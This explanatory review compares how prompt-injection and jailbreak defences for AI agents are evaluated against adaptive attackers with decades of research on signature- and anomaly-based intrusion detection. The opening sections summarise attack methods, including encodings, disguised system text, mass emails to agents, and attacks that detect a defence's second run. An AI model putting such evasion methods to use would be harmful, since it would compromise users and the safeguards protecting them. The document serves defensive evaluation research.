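The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed a test of direct prompt injection one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5, a model four months older, after OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, in training. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks generated by GPT-Red and on 3.77% of attacks hidden in content that agents process. The 0.05% figure is hard to generalise from because GPT-Red had also been used to train Sol.

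Jailbreaks show a similar split between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a red-team study of Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and the newer Fable 5.1, found that fixed disguises succeeded at most 0.2% of the time across 7,826 harmful requests. Nearly all the successes came from adaptive attackers. A test made up of the older static attacks now measures little on these models.

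### Are these attackers realistic?

A developer might reply that few real attackers enjoy such favourable conditions. The search used by Nasr and colleagues had access to a filter's confidence score for whether an input was an attack. The human competitors in their study watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, and their reinforcement learning attacker had 32 sessions of five attempts for each case. A criminal who sends a malicious email to a stranger usually has none of these advantages. Anthropic describes its own tests as deliberately permissive because real attackers generally don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and each further attempt makes detection more likely.

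But an attacker can practise away from the victim's system. Anyone can pay for access to a commercial model, set up a mailbox and attack the model privately until something works. The attack then has to transfer to the victim's system, and CAISI's attacks did transfer to tasks and environments they were not developed for. Gray Swan's attacker was effective against models newer than those it had practised on. Three of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested are not proprietary, so an attacker can probably practise against those too.

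Attacks developed against one model don't always transfer to later ones. In a test of agents that use a web browser, Anthropic's testers developed attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then tried them on later models. The attacks succeeded in 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1 without safeguards, and in none with all safeguards on. An attacker who can practise only on an old model may therefore be at a disadvantage.

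Keeping the defence secret seems to help only a little. The search succeeded 76% of the time against a Llama model that used MELON, even without any information about the defence. Given full details of the method, it succeeded 95% of the time by finding attacks that behave differently when they detect MELON's second run. The human competitors were not told which defences they might face, but at least one of them succeeded in every scenario.

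Successful searches also needed relatively few queries. The median ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence, and the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. In the jailbreak study of Anthropic's models, most successes came within the first one or two rewrites. A service that suspended users after a few suspicious requests could make repeated attempts harder, but only if it recognised the requests as suspicious.

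Attackers can also target many victims instead of attacking one repeatedly. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that falls for it. If each agent had a 0.1% chance of obeying the email, the attacker could expect one success. Those chances are unlikely to be independent, because many of the agents will run on the same model, so an attack that works on one may work on a large share of them.

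A 96% success rate in the laboratory does not mean that 96% of real attacks will succeed. The real rate depends on who attacks, how much they know and how hard they try, and none of these experiments measured that. Static tests don't measure it either, because they only represent attackers who copy an old attack and give up when it fails. Some attackers do behave this way, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful against them. But a developer who wants to claim protection against more capable attackers needs more evidence than a static score.

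### Stronger attacks, mostly of known kinds

Nearly all of this evidence concerns better versions of attacks that testers already understood. Nasr and colleagues reviewed the methods their search had found and noticed no completely new strategy. The methods included encodings, changes of language or format, and text disguised as a system record. The reinforcement learning attacker often imitated the system, which is also an old idea. Most of the successful attacks reworded or recombined known ones, and they succeeded because a person or program had fitted them to the defence.

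The June 2026 study and the Anthropic card support the same reading. All six adaptive attacks in the study put instructions into data the agent reads, and they differ mainly in how they search for effective wording. Gray Swan improved its attacker with longer training and a wider range of attacks, but Anthropic doesn't report that it found a new class of attack. CAISI calls its attacks novel but describes how the team developed them, not how they work, so they could be new in wording or in kind. CAISI also added malicious goals that AgentDojo had lacked, such as running a stranger's program on the user's computer. These goals broaden what the test covers but don't add a new way to get past the model.

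The failures that came through Opus 4.8 are the closest thing here to a mistaken threat model. Someone who assumed that attacks on Fable 5.1 would reach only Fable 5.1 would have tested the wrong system. The attacks were still prompt injections, but they reached a component that can't be inferred from the product's name.

The measured gaps are therefore minimum estimates of how far static scores overstate protection against all attacks. If carefully adapting ordinary techniques raises the success rate from 2% to 96%, the static score was badly wrong even without a new class of attack, which could only add to the risk. But a defence that withstands adaptive versions of today's attacks could still fail against a new class. These experiments don't show how likely that is, because none of them set out to test one.

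The results also don't show that every defence fails, because Nasr and colleagues left out systems that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted data. In most of their scenarios, an attack on such a system is bound to fail because the injected text arrives too late to change what the agent will do. But these systems suit a narrower range of tasks and make the agent noticeably less useful. The defences that did badly all let the agent choose its actions after reading the attacker's text, and relied on a model to recognise or resist the attack.

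## How did signature-based detection cope with new attacks?

Defenders of computer networks relied on recognising attacks for decades before anyone built an AI agent. Most of their tools used signatures, so they were prepared only for attacks that somebody had already described. In experiments, signatures missed most new attacks but caught some, and which ones they caught depended on what the new attacks had in common with old ones. Even so, *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) repeats the common view that such tools "fail entirely against novel variants".

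### From a byte pattern to a rule

If a signature is an exact string of bytes, changing a single byte of the attack can evade it. Teuwen and Zambon (2025) explain in *Ruling the Unruly* that the rules used in practice are more flexible. In Suricata, a widely used detection program, a rule specifies which protocol, traffic direction and part of the message to inspect, and what text or pattern to look for there. A rule can also require several matches before it raises an alert.

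An invented example shows how much rules can differ in breadth. An online shop's order page crashes if the quantity field contains more than 20 characters, and somebody publishes an attack that fills the field with 500 copies of the letter Q. The shop could use any of these rules:

- **Flag 500 Qs in a row.** This catches the published attack, but an attacker can switch to the letter Z.
- **Flag any long run of one character in the quantity field.** Now the attacker has to mix letters.
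- **Flag any quantity longer than 20 characters.** This rule describes the vulnerability instead of the attack, so it catches every attack on this fault, including those nobody has written yet. It will hardly ever flag a customer, because nobody orders a 21-digit number of shirts.
- **Flag any field longer than 20 characters, on any page.** This might catch an attack on a similar fault that nobody has discovered, but it also flags everyone with a long street address.

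A perfect signature would detect every instance of an attack without any false alarms. Vigna, Balzarotti and Robertson observe in *Testing Network-based Intrusion Detection Signatures Using Mutant Exploits* that good signatures are hard to write. The third rule comes close to perfection only because this fault has such a clear boundary. Rule writers often have to settle for detecting something that merely tends to accompany an attack. Teuwen and Zambon describe a rule that flags the default label that programs written in Go attach to their web requests. Some malware uses this label, but so do harmless programs, and a single harmless program can set off an alert with every request.

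Teuwen and Zambon also measured how a rule's breadth affects the number of unnecessary alerts, using 182 rules from a commercial security centre. They sorted the rules into six groups by kind of attack and compared broad and narrow rules within each group. Rules written to match a family of similar threats caused significantly more unnecessary alerts in three groups and made no significant difference in the other three. Some groups were very small, and one had only nine rules, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

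Rule writers don't seem to settle on a lasting balance between missed attacks and false alarms. In *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, Long and Evans (2026) followed 6,859 rules, which search computers' activity logs, through up to nine years of revisions. The detection logic changed at least once in about 56% of them, and between a quarter and a third of the rules alternated between catching more attacks and raising fewer false alarms.

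### The simulated air base

In 1998, the US military's research agency, DARPA, sponsored the first large comparison of intrusion detection systems on attacks they had and hadn't seen. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues describe it in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*. MIT Lincoln Laboratory built a network that imitated a small Air Force base. Programs simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers sending email, browsing the web and logging in to other machines. The organisers inserted more than 300 instances of 38 attacks into this traffic.

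Six research groups received seven weeks of traffic with the attacks labelled, which they used to write rules or train their systems. They then had to find the attacks in two weeks of unlabelled traffic. Some attack types appeared only in those two weeks. The organisers took some of these new types from recent real attacks and invented four themselves by looking for weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited.

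The headline results allow each system ten false alarms a day. With about 66,000 ordinary sessions a day, this means a false-positive rate of roughly 0.015%. At that level, the two best systems in each category detected between 63% and 93% of the old attacks on average. Their results on new attacks varied greatly by category:

| Kind of attack | Attacks in the test | Best detection, old and new together | Detection of new attacks |
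|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning a network for weaknesses | 17 | About 97% | About as good as for old ones |
| Gaining administrator rights from an ordinary account | 38 | 60–70% | About as good as for old ones |
| Denial of service (disrupting a machine or service) | 43 | 65% | Below 25% |
| Gaining access from outside | 22 | Below 35% | Below 25% |

Lippmann and colleagues write in their abstract that the best systems missed roughly half of the new attacks in the last two categories. In the detailed results, the systems did worse and missed more than three quarters. The "half" may refer to attack types that the three leading systems missed completely. These included all four of the invented attacks and five of the eleven other new or recent ones.

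Several of the missed attacks were obvious. One sent about 10,000 identical emails to a single user within seconds. A person watching the mail server would have noticed, but the systems had no rule for it. Another missed attack was much harder to spot. Once a day, it opened a hidden channel to an outside attacker through what looked like ordinary web browsing. Small changes to old attacks could also prevent detection. Most systems missed a variant of an attack from the training data that differed mainly in downloading smaller files.

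The systems did well on new ways of gaining administrator rights because many of these attacks ended by opening a command window with those rights, and the text that appears in such a window is easy to recognise. The attacks exploited different weaknesses from those in the training data, so in the terms used for AI attacks, many combined a new weakness with a familiar later step.

Learning the rules automatically did not solve the problem. One of the leading systems had extracted its rules from the labelled data by machine learning, while two others used rules written by hand, and Lippmann and colleagues found that neither approach detected new attacks with high accuracy. (An anomaly-based system, tested only on attempts to gain administrator rights on one type of machine, caught all 22 of them with slightly more than ten false alarms a day.)

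DARPA repeated the exercise in 1999, this time mainly to measure how systems dealt with new attacks. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) reports on 58 attack types, ten of which every system missed. This was partly because signatures for old attacks did not generalise to new ones, and partly because some systems did not examine the relevant kind of traffic, or did not examine it closely enough.

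The organisers had also redesigned old attacks to get past the kinds of network-based systems they had tested the year before. They encoded the attack programs, spread the steps over several sessions or delayed the last step until long after the attacker had logged out. Detection was poor for these adaptive attacks as well.

### What the air base could not show

The best-known criticism of both evaluations came from the computer scientist John McHugh, who argued in 2000 that the organisers had not shown that their artificial traffic resembled real traffic in the respects that cause false alarms, or that their mix of attacks was realistic. Lippmann and colleagues concede part of this. They had adjusted the wording of emails and files until the traffic produced about as many false alarms as real traffic in one Air Force detection system, but they warn that the rates might not hold at any actual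 site. Their network was also simpler than a real base's and had no firewalls.

These objections most weaken the figure of ten false alarms a day, which nobody should expect on a working network. The gap between old and new attacks is more reliable, because the same systems faced both in the same traffic. But its size depends on which new attacks the organisers chose. They would have found almost no gap if they had chosen only new scanning tools, whereas the leading systems would have caught almost nothing if all the new attacks had been like the four the organisers invented.

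### Old rules that caught new attacks

*Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks* (Holm, 2014) tested the claim that signatures can't detect zero-day attacks. Holm ran 356 severe attacks against Snort, another widely used detection program, using an old official rule set. The rule writers could in theory have known about 173 of these attacks. The other 183 were newer than the rule set, so they counted as zero-days. Testing an old rule set against newer attacks is a simple way to simulate how a defence would face future ones.

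Snort detected 54% of the known attacks on average, and 17% of the zero-days. Some of the zero-day detections came from rules that were prone to false alarms or easy to evade, so Holm put the conservative estimate at 8.2%. At that rate, signatures offer some protection against new attacks, but not enough to be the only defence. Snort also missed nearly half of the known attacks, even though its rules could have covered them.

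An old rule can catch a new attack because an attack has several parts and usually only some of them are new. Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026), in *Zero Day Attacks*, reviewed 937 zero-day vulnerabilities recorded over about 20 years and found that although the vulnerabilities were new, what attackers did with them was mostly familiar. In the Log4Shell attacks of 2021, for example, attackers exploited a previously unknown flaw that had been present in common logging software for more than eight years, but their goal of running their own programs on someone else's machine was very old. A rule that detects a later step like this can work regardless of how the attacker got in.

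This finding warrants some caution because the databases contain only discovered attacks, and attacks with unfamiliar behaviour are more likely to go undiscovered. A familiar goal also doesn't help defenders detect an attack that leaves no recognisable trace, and Jibunoh and colleagues point out that some zero-day attacks look statistically normal. These include attacks that exploited Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read data from the memory of web servers.

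Teuwen and Zambon found an old detection rule that caught newer malware. Computers infected with the Zeus malware tried long lists of machine-generated web addresses until they found one that their controller had registered. Most of the addresses did not exist, so an infected machine produced a stream of failed lookups. The rule, last updated in 2014, recognised the structure of these addresses and raised an alert after several failures. Years later, it led the security centre to an infection with different malware that used a similar trick. The rule caused hardly any unnecessary work, even though it was broad enough to catch the newer malware.

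For attacks on AI systems, this suggests looking for the parts of an attack that the attacker can't change. Rewording an attack defeats any signature that depends on the wording, but an injected instruction to forward a user's mail must still name a destination that the attacker controls. A rule that flags unfamiliar destinations could therefore still work after thousands of rewordings. An attack that recombines known components gives the defender more chances to detect it, because each component could trigger its own rule. But one component can also hide another, as in the encoded attacks of 1999. An encoded prompt injection, for example, doesn't contain the words that a filter for the plain version looks for.

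Holm's percentages should not be applied to language models. Attack code for a conventional program has to fit the machine's instructions and the program's input format, which limits how much it can vary. A person can word the same request to a language model in a huge number of ways, so signatures based on the text of the attack will probably do worse, though signatures based on what the system does afterwards may do better.

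### Waiting for a signature

Even after an attack is known, somebody has to write, test and distribute a rule to detect it. *Analysis of update delays in Signature-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Gascon, Orfila and Blasco, 2011) measured how long this took for new Snort rules released between November 2007 and August 2010. The median rule arrived 27 days after the vulnerability entered CVE, the standard public list of vulnerabilities. Where a working attack had been published, the median rule came 145.5 days after it, and only about 4% of rules came out on the same day or earlier. The averages were longer, at 237 and 403 days respectively, because some rules arrived years late. Users who did not pay for the rules waited up to another 30 days.

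One of the latest rules shows how a variant of an attack can evade a signature for a known weakness. In 1999, researchers disclosed a flaw that let an attacker disable Windows NT machines, and a rule for attacks sent over one network protocol soon followed. The second rule, for the same attack over another protocol, came out in 2009, after somebody had publicly shown that this also worked. An attacker who discovered the variant early could have used it for almost ten years without triggering the first rule.

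Late rules were still useful because attackers keep using a vulnerability after its disclosure. Jibunoh and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that zero-day vulnerabilities stay hidden for 312 days on average, and that attacks on them become almost ten times as frequent once they are public. A signature does nothing while the vulnerability is hidden but can help against the more frequent attacks that follow. Gascon and colleagues found that 93% of the rules came out later than the software update that removed the flaw. In principle the update makes the signature unnecessary, but large organisations can take a long time to update all their machines, and the signature gives them some protection in the meantime.

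The centre that Teuwen and Zambon studied needed both very new and very old rules to detect incidents. Over 390 days, it reported 42 incidents at two client organisations. Four were detected only by rules at most a week old, and ten only by rules that nobody had updated for more than two years. The centre believed it had missed no incidents within its remit, but it based this belief on its dealings with customers, who might not have noticed a truly new attack either.

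### Why signatures survived

Signatures remained in wide use despite such results. Gascon and colleagues reported in 2011 that about 65% of new installations used only the signatures that the vendor recommended, and that just 10% or so of companies made advanced use of their systems, for example by writing their own rules or adding anomaly detection. They attributed this mainly to the number of false alarms that anomaly detectors raised.

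A well-written signature is precise. At Teuwen and Zambon's security centre, about 80% of the rules that fired did so less than once a day. The full rule set was much less precise, with around 30 million alerts for the 42 incidents, but a small minority of rules caused most of the noise. An analyst rewrote some of the noisiest, and the new versions raised 98% fewer alerts over 27 days. On a standard set of recorded attacks, they still caught every successful attack the originals had caught. Engineers can make such repairs because a rule is a short text that specifies exactly what triggers it.

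The same quality makes the alerts easier to explain. An analyst who gets an alert from a rule for a particular piece of malware knows what to look for and which machine to examine first, while an analyst alerted only to unusual traffic has to work all of that out. Long and Evans give this as a reason why rules still dominate in practice despite years of research on machine learning, because rules record expert knowledge in a form that people can read and adjust step by step.

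Signatures are also easy to share. One person can write a rule and thousands of organisations can install it the same day, whereas a profile of normal activity has to be learned separately for each network. The two public collections that Long and Evans studied contained 4,204 and 2,655 rules, including some that had since been withdrawn. The security centre combined public and commercial rules with rules it wrote itself, and updated them daily. However, attackers can also read public rules and check their attacks against them before using them.

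Current products mostly add other methods to signatures instead of replacing them. According to *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), large systems often use Snort or Suricata to match signatures and Zeek to record and analyse network behaviour around each alert. An analyst can then see what else the suspicious machine was doing. On individual computers, rules that search activity logs serve a similar purpose, and security centres combine their alerts with those from the network.

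Some systems go further and let an anomaly detector raise its own alerts. *Hybrid LLM-Enhanced Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Threats in IoT Networks* (2025) describes the simplest design, in which the system flags an event if either signature matching or anomaly detection does. The system therefore catches every attack that either method would catch alone, including new attacks for which no signature exists, but it also raises the false alarms of both.

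## Why did anomaly-based detection not solve the problem?

A detector that flags whatever is unusual needs no description of an attack, so it should be able to catch new attacks. The idea is nearly as old as intrusion detection. In 1980, James Anderson suggested that someone misusing another person's account would stand out by working at odd hours, logging in unusually often, reading unusual amounts of data, or using files and programs in an unusual pattern. In *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, Denning (1987) extended this to security violations in general, hypothesizing that they leave abnormal patterns in a system's audit records, the log entries a computer writes when people log in, open files or run programs. The model did not depend on any particular vulnerability or type of intrusion.

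### From a profile to an alarm

In Denning's model, a profile describes how a user or program normally behaves. It tracks some quantity, such as the number of files a user opens in a day, and fits a statistical model to the past values. One of the simplest models uses their mean m and standard deviation s, and flags a new value x if it lies more than k standard deviations from the mean:

|x − m| > k × s

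Suppose a secretary opens 40 files on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10. If k is 4, the detector flags any day with more than 80. It would catch a thief who used the secretary's account to copy 500 files in an afternoon. But it would also flag the secretary on the day the office moved its documents to a new server, and it would probably miss a thief who copied 20 files a day for a month.

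The threshold determines the false-positive rate, but k alone isn't enough to calculate it. If the daily counts follow a bell curve, a harmless day falls outside four standard deviations about once in 16,000 days. Denning cites Chebyshev's inequality, which makes no assumption about the curve's shape and guarantees only that at most 1/k² of the values lie that far out, or one day in 16 when k is 4. Human activity tends to have a long tail of odd but harmless days, so the true rate may be anywhere between these two rates.

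Later detectors replaced the mean with more elaborate models. An autoencoder, for example, is a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal traffic, and the larger its error on a new event, the more unusual the event is. According to *IDSForge* (2026), current detectors still end by comparing a single score with a threshold. The resulting boundary between normal and abnormal is hard to interpret and goes out of date as traffic changes, and small changes to an event can move the event across the boundary.

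### Why a low false-positive rate is not low enough

Harmless events vastly outnumber attacks, so even a tiny false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) introduces the problem with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives outnumber true positives by about a hundred to one.

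Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users. It writes a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. The base rate r is therefore 20 in a million, or 2 in 100,000. Let d be the share of attack records that the detector flags, and f its false-positive rate. Flagged attack records make up rd of all records, and flagged harmless ones make up (1 − r)f. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are real is:

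rd / [rd + (1 − r)f]

The table gives Axelsson's main results, with the corresponding number of records per day. The last row applies the same formula to a false-positive rate of 1%.

| False-positive rate | Detection rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 20 | 10 | About two thirds |
| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | 14 | 10 | 58% |
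| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 20 | 10,000 | 0.2% |

(Axelsson's paper prints the first result as "0.66%", but the formula gives 0.66.)

The ratio of real alarms to false ones shows why the false-positive rate matters so much:

real / false = [r / (1 − r)] × (d / f)

Here r / (1 − r), the ratio of attack records to harmless ones, is about 1 in 50,000. A detector must be 50,000 times as likely to flag an attack record as a harmless one for half of its alarms to be real. Raising the detection rate from 70% to 100% improves the ratio of real to false alarms by a factor of only 1.4, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth improves it tenfold. Axelsson concludes that the limiting factor for a detector is its ability to suppress false alarms, not its ability to recognise intrusions. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this, since a detector that never raised an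 alarm would classify about 99.998% of the records correctly.

At such a small installation, a detector that judges each group of ten records as one event and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 produces about 100 false alarms a day, alongside at most two real ones. One person could perhaps check them all, but Axelsson expected the security officer to learn to ignore them. Burglars have long exploited this habit, and Axelsson cites a 1940s US Marine Corps sabotage manual for the tactic of defeating electronic alarms during the day, when guards are used to false ones.

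*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier study that gives some experimental support for this. One group of people learned to judge simulated alarms from a set in which 52% were real, and another from a set in which 12% were. When both groups then judged a set in which 32% were real, the group trained on the 52% set found more of the attacks and mistook fewer false alarms for attacks. Even 12% is well above the 2% in Axelsson's example.

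Axelsson's results depend on the assumption of two intrusions a day. With 200 a day, two thirds of the alarms would be real even at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. But measurements from a working security centre suggest that the assumption was not too pessimistic. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied a centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. As *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) summarises their findings, 0.01% of the alerts were true attacks, which works out at between two and 13 a day. Another 27% were attempted attacks that did not lead to a compromise.

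The same arithmetic applies to signatures, and Axelsson doubted that they could reach a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 while still catching most intrusions. But engineers can rewrite a signature that raises too many false alarms more easily than they can fix a detector whose only rule is to flag unusual events.

Researchers have been slow to accept how low the false-alarm rate has to be. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, recalls that the data-mining detectors popular around 2000 never got below about one false alarm per 1,000 events, and finds that the field still has no clear idea of what counts as low. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a model for spotting attackers who misuse legitimate programs already on a machine. Once in use, the model raised far more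 false alarms than its developers had expected, and they later traced the excess to the base rate.

### Unusual but harmless

Better algorithms might in principle lower the false-positive rate, but by 2010 researchers had been trying for two decades and hardly anyone used the results on working networks. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why machine learning had done so much better in other fields.

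They point first to the harm that mistakes can do. An online shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, and a spell-checker can often fix the error when a program misreads a scanned letter. Even a spam filter can let some spam through, provided it doesn't throw away real mail. An intrusion detector can tolerate neither missed detections nor false alarms, because a single missed attack can do serious damage and each false alarm takes up an analyst's time.

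Unlike a spam filter, which can learn from millions of examples of both spam and ordinary mail, an anomaly detector has to learn from normal activity alone, because nobody has examples of attacks that do not exist yet. Traffic known to be free of attacks is also hard to obtain, since a large sample of real traffic may well contain attacks that nobody has noticed. If it does, the detector learns to treat them as normal.

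Sommer and Paxson's most important objection is that "unusual" and "malicious" mean different things, a problem they call the semantic gap. Whether an unusual event is an attack depends on facts that the traffic does not contain, such as what the organisation allows. Large file transfers between strangers may be routine at a university and a serious breach at a bank. At Yang and colleagues' security centre, 49% of the alerts were correct matches for activity that turned out to have a legitimate business reason. Measuring unusualness better would not have helped with these, because the detection had worked as intended.

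Normal traffic is also much less regular than profiling requires. Even without an attack, the number, size and duration of connections can vary widely within minutes. Averages over several hours are steadier and follow predictable patterns, such as a quiet night after a busy day, but they can hide a short attack.

Good test data would at least show how much these problems matter, but organisations seldom publish their traffic because it contains private information. In 2010, researchers still relied heavily on the DARPA recordings and a data set derived from them, both more than ten years old. Sommer and Paxson argue that a good score on such data means little until someone finds out what the detector responds to. It may have learned to recognise a quirk in how the organisers generated their attacks that would not appear on a real network.

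### Malicious but normal-looking

An attacker can also exploit the semantic gap by doing harm through actions that look ordinary. Jibunoh and colleagues reviewed zero-day vulnerabilities and found mostly familiar behaviour behind them. They criticise many designers of machine-learning detectors for assuming that an attack on an unknown flaw will also involve unknown behaviour, and they conclude that anomaly detectors are by definition not trained to detect zero-day attacks. This conclusion is too strong, because an action that is familiar in general can still be very unusual for a particular program. A mail server that suddenly opens a command window is worth investigating, whatever flaw caused it. But the criticism is sound where researchers report success against "zero-days" that they simulated by making traffic look strange.

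Attackers can also deliberately make an attack look normal. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) tried this on one of the more promising kinds of anomaly detector. It monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to a network. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) had shown that short sequences of these calls distinguish normal from abnormal behaviour well in several common Unix programs. The basic version of the method records every run of six consecutive calls that a program makes in normal use, then counts later runs that are missing from this record.

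Wagner and Soto padded a published attack with system calls that did not change its outcome. They used a search program to choose the padding so that every short run of calls, including those containing the harmful ones, was already in the detector's record. They found a suitable sequence within a few hours. Because this sequence produced no mismatches, a stricter threshold would not have caught it.

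Wagner and Soto assume that the attacker knows how the detector works and can guess most of the record, since the same program behaves similarly on similar machines. They are careful about how much they claim to have shown. They tested one attack on one program against one detector, and they checked the padded sequence against the record without running a finished attack on a protected machine. Their test shows that the weakness exists, but not how many attackers could exploit it.

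The proposed remedies make the profile more specific. These detectors usually ignored the details of each call, so opening an ordinary file looked the same as opening the password file. Recording the details, and whether each call succeeded, would give an attacker less freedom to imitate normal behaviour. But a more specific profile is also likely to exclude more harmless behaviour, so making imitation harder may cause more false alarms.

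Wagner and Soto also criticise how researchers tested such detectors. Papers often measured whether a new design caught the attacks that were popular at the time, and few examined what an attacker might do once the design was widely used. In effect, developers were using static tests to evaluate a method intended to catch new attacks.

### Variants are easier than new classes

Sommer and Paxson explain the disappointing results more generally, arguing that machine learning is better at finding things that resemble its examples than things that resemble none of them. A shop's recommendations work because the system looks for customers with similar tastes. A spam filter compares each message with many examples of both spam and legitimate mail. An anomaly detector has examples only of normal activity and has to treat anything unlike them as suspicious. This works in what Sommer and Paxson call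 a closed world, where the examples cover all normal activity, but no real network is closed in this way. They conclude that machine learning is better suited to finding variants of known attacks than new ones, which is the reverse of the usual argument for anomaly detection.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) compared these two abilities directly. Zaro originally planned to use modified versions of known attacks as a substitute for zero-days, and held back some real attack classes only to check that the substitute was realistic. The detectors did so much worse on the held-back classes than on the modified attacks that the difference became the subject of the paper.

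Zaro used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public collection of recorded network connections, each described by 82 numbers such as its duration and packet sizes. Zaro trained four detectors on labelled examples of both harmless connections and attacks. Two of them, a random forest and XGBoost, combine many decision trees, and the other two, a 1D-CNN and an FT-Transformer, are small neural networks. Zaro set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless connections as attacks, and repeated every experiment five times with different samples.

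To make variants of known attacks, Zaro searched for changes to the 42 numbers an attacker could influence that would best hide the attack. The changes could at most roughly double a typical number. This is comparable to rewording a jailbreak. To simulate new attacks, Zaro removed one of six attack classes from the training data, retrained the detectors and tested them on the missing class. For comparison, the table also includes two anomaly detectors trained only on harmless connections, an autoencoder and an isolation forest. The isolation forest rates a connection as unusual if a few random divisions of the data separate it from the rest.

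| Detector | Known attacks, modified to evade it | Held-out attack classes, average |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| 1D-CNN | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% |
| Isolation forest (anomaly-based) | – | 10.5% |
| Autoencoder (anomaly-based) | – | 4.6% |

Using the first column to estimate protection against new attacks would have given errors of 24 to 72 percentage points. The column would also have been little help in choosing a detector, because XGBoost withstood modified attacks as well as the random forest did but caught about half as many attacks from unfamiliar classes.

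The averages combine very different results for different attack classes. All four trained detectors caught nearly every attack in which many machines flood a server together, even when that class was missing from training. Their training data still included floods from single machines, which probably look similar. Password guessing was less similar to the remaining classes. The random forest caught 57% of it, and the other three detectors each caught at most about 4%. Results also depended heavily on chance. The FT-Transformer caught 88% of the connections in a held-out botnet class in one of its five runs, and none in the other four.

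The two anomaly detectors did worse on average than all four detectors that had trained on other attacks, even though they should have had an advantage in this test because every attack was equally new to them. Nearly all of the isolation forest's 10.5% came from one class, scans that probe a network for open services. It caught 61% of these scans but less than 2% of any other class.

Yet both were fairly good at ranking. The autoencoder would give a randomly chosen attack a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless connection about 90% of the time. But to trigger an alarm at a 1% false-positive rate, an attack has to look stranger than 99% of harmless connections, and few did. XGBoost had the same difficulty with scans it had not trained on. It would rank them correctly about 95% of the time but caught only 10%.

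Even a 1% false-positive rate is lenient, since it would mean 10,000 false alarms a day at Axelsson's installation. A stricter threshold could only lower the detection rates in the table.

The study has several limits. Zaro modified the numbers that describe a connection, not the connection itself, and most of the modified descriptions were inconsistent. For example, the data rate might not match the amount of data and the duration. Correcting these inconsistencies did not remove the gap. Two of the six classes had only 221 and 32 test connections in each run, but leaving them out made little difference to the range. Zaro also tested three of the trained detectors on a second, more recent data set, where the gap ranged from 16 to 68 points. On that data set, the random forest caught 83% of attacks from held-out classes and XGBoost caught 71%, so poor results on new attacks are not inevitable.

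A held-out attack class is also an imperfect substitute for a new one, because the results depend on how researchers divide attacks into classes. If Zaro had treated the two kinds of flood as one class and held it out, the detectors would have had no similar attack to learn from. Larger neural networks might do better than the small ones in the study, and Zaro didn't test training methods designed to improve either kind of performance. The comparison therefore supports Sommer and Paxson's claim on these recordings but doesn't show how large the gap is elsewhere.

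### Where it works

Sommer and Paxson do not reject anomaly detection, but advise researchers to start from a clear threat model and give the detector a narrow task. Hofmeyr and colleagues' method fits this advice. A system program does only a few things, so the record of its normal behaviour can be fairly complete, especially since they both exercised as many of the program's functions as possible and observed it in real use. The anomaly-based system that caught every attempt to gain administrator rights in the first DARPA test had a similarly narrow task, on one type of machine. However, the attackers in that test had not tried to imitate a program's normal behaviour, as Wagner and Soto later did.

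A profile also lasts longer if the activity it describes is stable, so it should work better for a machine that does the same job every day than for an office network whose staff keep installing new programs. When Zaro trained three of the detectors on earlier traffic and tested them on later traffic, their false-positive rates rose from the intended 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%, even though the recordings were made on only five days.

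Anomaly scores that are too unreliable to justify an alarm can still be useful. Results from the model for spotting misused programs can be filtered first, as its developers recommend, for example by removing commands already known to be harmless. An organisation can also combine several weak signals. Roelofs et al. (2024) tested a model that did this with existing alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees, and it identified all 592 known attacks with only two false alarms. This is consistent with Axelsson's argument, because attacks are presumably much more common among alerts than among raw records. However, such a model cannot detect an attack that none of the original detectors noticed.

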